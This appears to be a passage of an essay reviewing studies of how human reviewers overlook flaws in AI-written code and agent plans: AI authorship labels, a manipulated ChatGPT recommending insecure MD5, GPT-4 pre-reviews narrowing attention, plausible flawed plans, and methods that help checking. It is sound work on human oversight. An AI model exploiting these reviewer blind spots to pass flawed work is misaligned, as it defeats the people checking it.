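Measuring how conventional code is does not show what reviewers overlook. A direct test would put the same flaw in conventional and odd-looking versions of the code and compare how often reviewers find it. The versions should be equally neat, with the same layout and equally clear names, because people may trust neat code even if it follows no common pattern.

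In the online-shop example, the conventional version could search for the order number and save the order if it finds nothing. The odd version could load all existing order numbers into a set, add the new one, and save the order only if the set has grown. Both fail in the same way when two copies of the program run at once. A language model's surprise scores could confirm that the odd version is less conventional.

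Reviewers should also see correct versions of both programs, since they may object to odd code whether or not it has a flaw. Suppose a test gave these results, which are invented:

| Version | Reviewers who object to flawed code (%) | Reviewers who object to correct code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 40 | 10 |
| Odd-looking | 60 | 30 |

Reviewers here miss more flaws in the conventional code, which seems to confirm the worry. A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is

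d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of flawed programs the reviewers object to, F is the share of correct programs they object to, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In this example d′ is about 1.0 for the conventional code and 0.8 for the odd code. The reviewers are slightly better at telling flawed from correct code when it looks conventional, and they object to odd code more often because they are more suspicious of it, whether or not it is flawed.

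As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested for the Einstellung effect in people checking AI-written code or plans. The closest experiments vary the code's stated author, give people faulty advice, or ask them to check a plan. They are better evidence about trust in the machine and lack of knowledge than about the Einstellung effect.

### The same code with a different label

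If reviewers miss flaws because they trust AI, they should treat the same code differently when they think AI was involved. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A randomly assigned note beside each piece gave the author's rank, junior or very senior, and whether the author had used AI.

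The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. The junior label lowered both ratings, although the code was the same. The AI label may have mattered so little because 98 per cent of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, where engineers who had used AI got lower ratings, but only from reviewers who had not adopted it.

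Engineers mentioned AI in only 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code, and in 7 of 236 on the other code, so some may not have noticed the label. The published results also don't include how many planted bugs the engineers found, only ratings and the number of comments.

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring missed flaws. In the study, 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed code revision labelled as the work of a person or of AI. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

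Difficulty understanding the code explains this result better than trust in the machine does. It also suggests that the direct test could have the opposite result. Odd-looking code is often harder to follow, so reviewers might miss more flaws in it than in conventional code.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the same passage for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 15 seconds (60 per cent) for a complicated 25-line passage but made a negligible difference for simple ones. It did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between fixations, which suggests that they scanned the code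 no more closely.

One of the simple passages contained an error within a familiar pattern. It converted Celsius to Kelvin in the same style as the functions around it, but its description said "Fahrenheit". Khojah and colleagues did not measure who noticed this error or the faults they had planted, so it is unclear whether the extra time on labelled code helped.

A game developer in the study said that strange code written by a person probably has a reason behind it, whereas strange code written by AI immediately stands out. If many reviewers think this way, they will give extra scrutiny only to AI code that looks odd.

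Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, had 28 developers check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only half of them where the code came from. Rahman and colleagues report that knowing the source increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. These experiments give little reason to think that an AI label by itself makes reviewers careless.

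### Accepting insecure advice

People can still rely too much on an AI system when they ask it for help. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues ran an experiment with 76 people in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an old hash function (a way of turning data into a short code) with well-known weaknesses. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on the advice.

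These people may have missed the flaw partly because MD5 is familiar from many older programs. But some may not have known that MD5 is unsafe, and a general warning would not have told them. Others may have known but trusted ChatGPT's judgement over their own. The Einstellung effect is most likely in people who could explain the weakness if asked, but accepted MD5 without thinking of it.

*Helpful or Harmful?* also describes an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which 47 people solved security-related programming tasks. Those with access to an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks but rated it as more secure. Other studies found much smaller differences, and in one, Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems. Misplaced trust or a lack of security knowledge explains Perry's result better than fixation on a familiar solution does.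 The models in these studies were much weaker than current ones.

### Starting from an AI's review

Many teams now have an AI system comment on code before a person reviews it. The comments could draw the reviewer's attention to the places they mention and away from the rest of the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to errors in logic.

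For a third of the reviews, developers worked without help. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit or extend. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but presented it as automatic.

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review (median, %) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
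| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments concentrated on the code those comments pointed to. Each reviewer covered about as many lines as reviewers without the comments, but different people's reviews overlapped more. That overlap matters to a team that relies on a second reviewer to notice what the first one missed.

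GPT-4's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted problems on average. If people had kept all of these and found half of the others, as they did without help, they would have reported about 71 per cent (42 + 0.5 × 58), but they reported 50 per cent. The calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and because the problems GPT-4 missed may also be harder for people. One problem GPT-4 missed was a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

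The results are also imprecise. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, GPT-4's review left the odds of reporting a planted problem almost unchanged, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. Reviewers still looked for problems themselves, adding nearly five on average, though few of these can have been planted.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the result, because reviews took about as long with GPT-4's help as without it, though reviewers spent some of that time reading its comments. The Einstellung effect in the strict sense also fits poorly, because the comments were new to the reviewers. The result is more like the finding that people who see the names of some American states recall fewer of the remaining ones. The same pattern could also arise if reviewers trusted GPT-4 to have already found the main problems. Telling reviewers that the same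 comments came from a colleague would help separate these explanations.

### Plans that look fine

A plan is shorter than the code it leads to and uses ordinary language, so it should be easier to check. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent planned six everyday tasks in a simulation, and three of its plans were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result.

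The next table gives the share of people who trusted each plan when they could not edit it, calculated from He and colleagues' figures. The last two columns show how often the agent succeeded when it worked without further supervision.

| Task | Plan | Trusted it (%) | Correct result, original plan (%) | Correct result, people could edit the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84 | 0 | 10 |
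| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84 | 78 | 66 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94 | 44 | 36 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96 | 95 | 75 |
| Book flights | Correct | 85 | 98 | 92 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81 | 6 | 3 |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

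However, trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The researchers gave the credit card plan only three points out of five, but it led to the right result 78 per cent of the time. The currency plan is a clearer case of a missed flaw, because it never worked unless someone changed it. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the agent left one transaction out.

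A person could have followed the currency plan without trouble, since buying and selling currency can easily be one item on a list. The plan was faulty because of a software rule that participants had learned only from a short tutorial, so lack of knowledge best explains their mistake. They had to remember this unfamiliar rule and apply it to a plan that looked sensible, whereas the chess experts who avoided familiar but losing moves could see the pieces and knew the rules thoroughly.

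Editing made some plans worse. When people could edit the correct plan for setting alarms, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent. Encouraging people to be more critical can therefore do harm if they don't know what is wrong, though experienced programmers would presumably make fewer such mistakes when editing a plan for code.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Even when people could approve or correct every action, fewer than a quarter of the trips were correct. People could compare the itinerary with the request, but the request listed many details, so some probably didn't check them all. They may have lacked time or interest, and there is no sign that the itineraries were especially familiar.

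*When Should Users Check?* (2025) gives another reason why people overlook an agent's mistakes. In a preliminary study, participants searched records of an agent's work for where it had gone wrong. Because the agent had carried on after its first mistake, some trusted it to correct itself later and so overlooked where the error began. Participants who knew the cooking game Overcooked well went straight to the important moments of a game, so experience probably helped them.

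### Copying an example

Seeing an example solution can make it harder to think of a better one. In *Design Fixation*, Jansson and Smith (1991) asked designers to invent things such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Those who first saw a flawed sample design used its features more often than those who saw no sample, even features that the instructions ruled out, such as a drinking straw.

Lack of knowledge can't easily explain this, since the instructions named the fault. Fixation on the example is a better explanation, although some designers may have taken the example as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Such fixation was not the Einstellung effect in the strict sense, because the designers had only just seen the example.

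*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to an initial example than a comparison group did. The AI users also had fewer ideas, and their ideas were less varied and less original.

Unlike designers, reviewers can approve existing work without producing anything new. These experiments therefore suggest that an agent's solution could keep reviewers from thinking of a better one, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewers would notice a bug.

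### What practitioners say about distrust

Developers have their own theories about how AI code affects reviewers. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, used a language model to label the claims in them, and built a theory from the result. These data show what practitioners believe, and some of the texts may be advertising or AI-written.

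Many of these practitioners share the worry about conventional code. One wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and others described senior developers who approve familiar-looking code with subtle bugs. Based on this, Agarwal and colleagues propose, for others to test, that plausible-looking code makes reviews less thorough. Their idea of plausibility includes both how clean and how conventional the code is, so a direct test would have to separate the two.

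Some practitioners, by contrast, say they review AI code more carefully because they distrust it. One wrote, "I read every line like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues propose that such scepticism makes reviews slower but more effective, and that it can compensate for the code's plausible appearance.

Surveys suggest that such distrust is common. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries to compare pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) by people and by AI. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61 per cent that they required more evidence before approving them. Some 44 per cent said they would block an AI pull request if doubts remained, compared with 19 per cent for a human one. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a smaller workshop in which practitioners raised lack of trust in AI code five times and excessive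 trust twice.

But people may not review as carefully as they say. In an earlier survey, *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), only 40 per cent said they reviewed AI-written code differently from human code. Many of Khojah's participants said they read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent longer on it. Zhou and colleagues observed one developer paste in a whole dashboard without reading it.

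Records of real projects are also ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the agent-written pull requests accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 per cent, similar to the share for human-written ones. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became less careful over time. Both findings could be true if more changes are reviewed but each review is less thorough.

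### What helps people check

People can avoid being influenced by an AI's answer by working out their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, report that such methods reduced over-reliance more than the AI's explanations did, but that people found the most effective ones frustrating.

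Tufano and colleagues similarly suggest showing reviewers an automatic review only after they have submitted their own, though they did not test this. Working out a complete program first would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. A reviewer could instead spend a minute listing what might go wrong before opening the change.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two quicker methods on AI plans. In July and August 2025, 214 people checked plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained an error: an unsuitable step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

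People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered a what-if question about a change to the plan accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but not from the people who did neither exercise. Participants found the what-if question more helpful than looking for assumptions, so their impressions were a poor guide to what worked.

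In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions lowered the odds of an accurate answer by 55 per cent compared with doing neither exercise. This appears to contradict the first analysis. But the order of all four groups is exactly reversed from the first analysis, and people appear more accurate on the flawed tasks, although the raw figures show the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, looking for assumptions did help, but confirming this would require checking the data.

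The method would suit the online-shop plan, which works only if orders arrive one at a time. A reviewer who wrote down that assumption would have a good chance of seeing the flaw. Ghosh's participants could also choose from assumptions that GPT-4o had suggested, so any benefit may have come partly from these hints. Of the prompts in this experiment, the what-if question was the closest to asking people to consider alternatives. Its poor result suggests that imagining a change to a plan isn't enough to reveal what is wrong with it.

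None of these experiments compared reviewers with and without a checklist. A checklist could remind someone to ask about two orders arriving at once. Such reminders would help most when the flaw is missing code, but they would not help with a problem that nobody had thought to list.

None of these experiments directly tested the benefit of running code either. Developers in Tufano's experiment could run the programs and their tests in all three conditions, so it couldn't measure how much this helped. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that applies the same idea to plans by letting people run part of a plan and inspect the result before continuing.

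He and colleagues' currency task gives some indirect evidence that seeing results helps. Among people who could not edit the flawed plan, only 16 per cent distrusted it beforehand, but 46 per cent distrusted the outcome after the agent had carried out the plan and missed a transaction. Over half still accepted the outcome, perhaps because they didn't compare it with the request.
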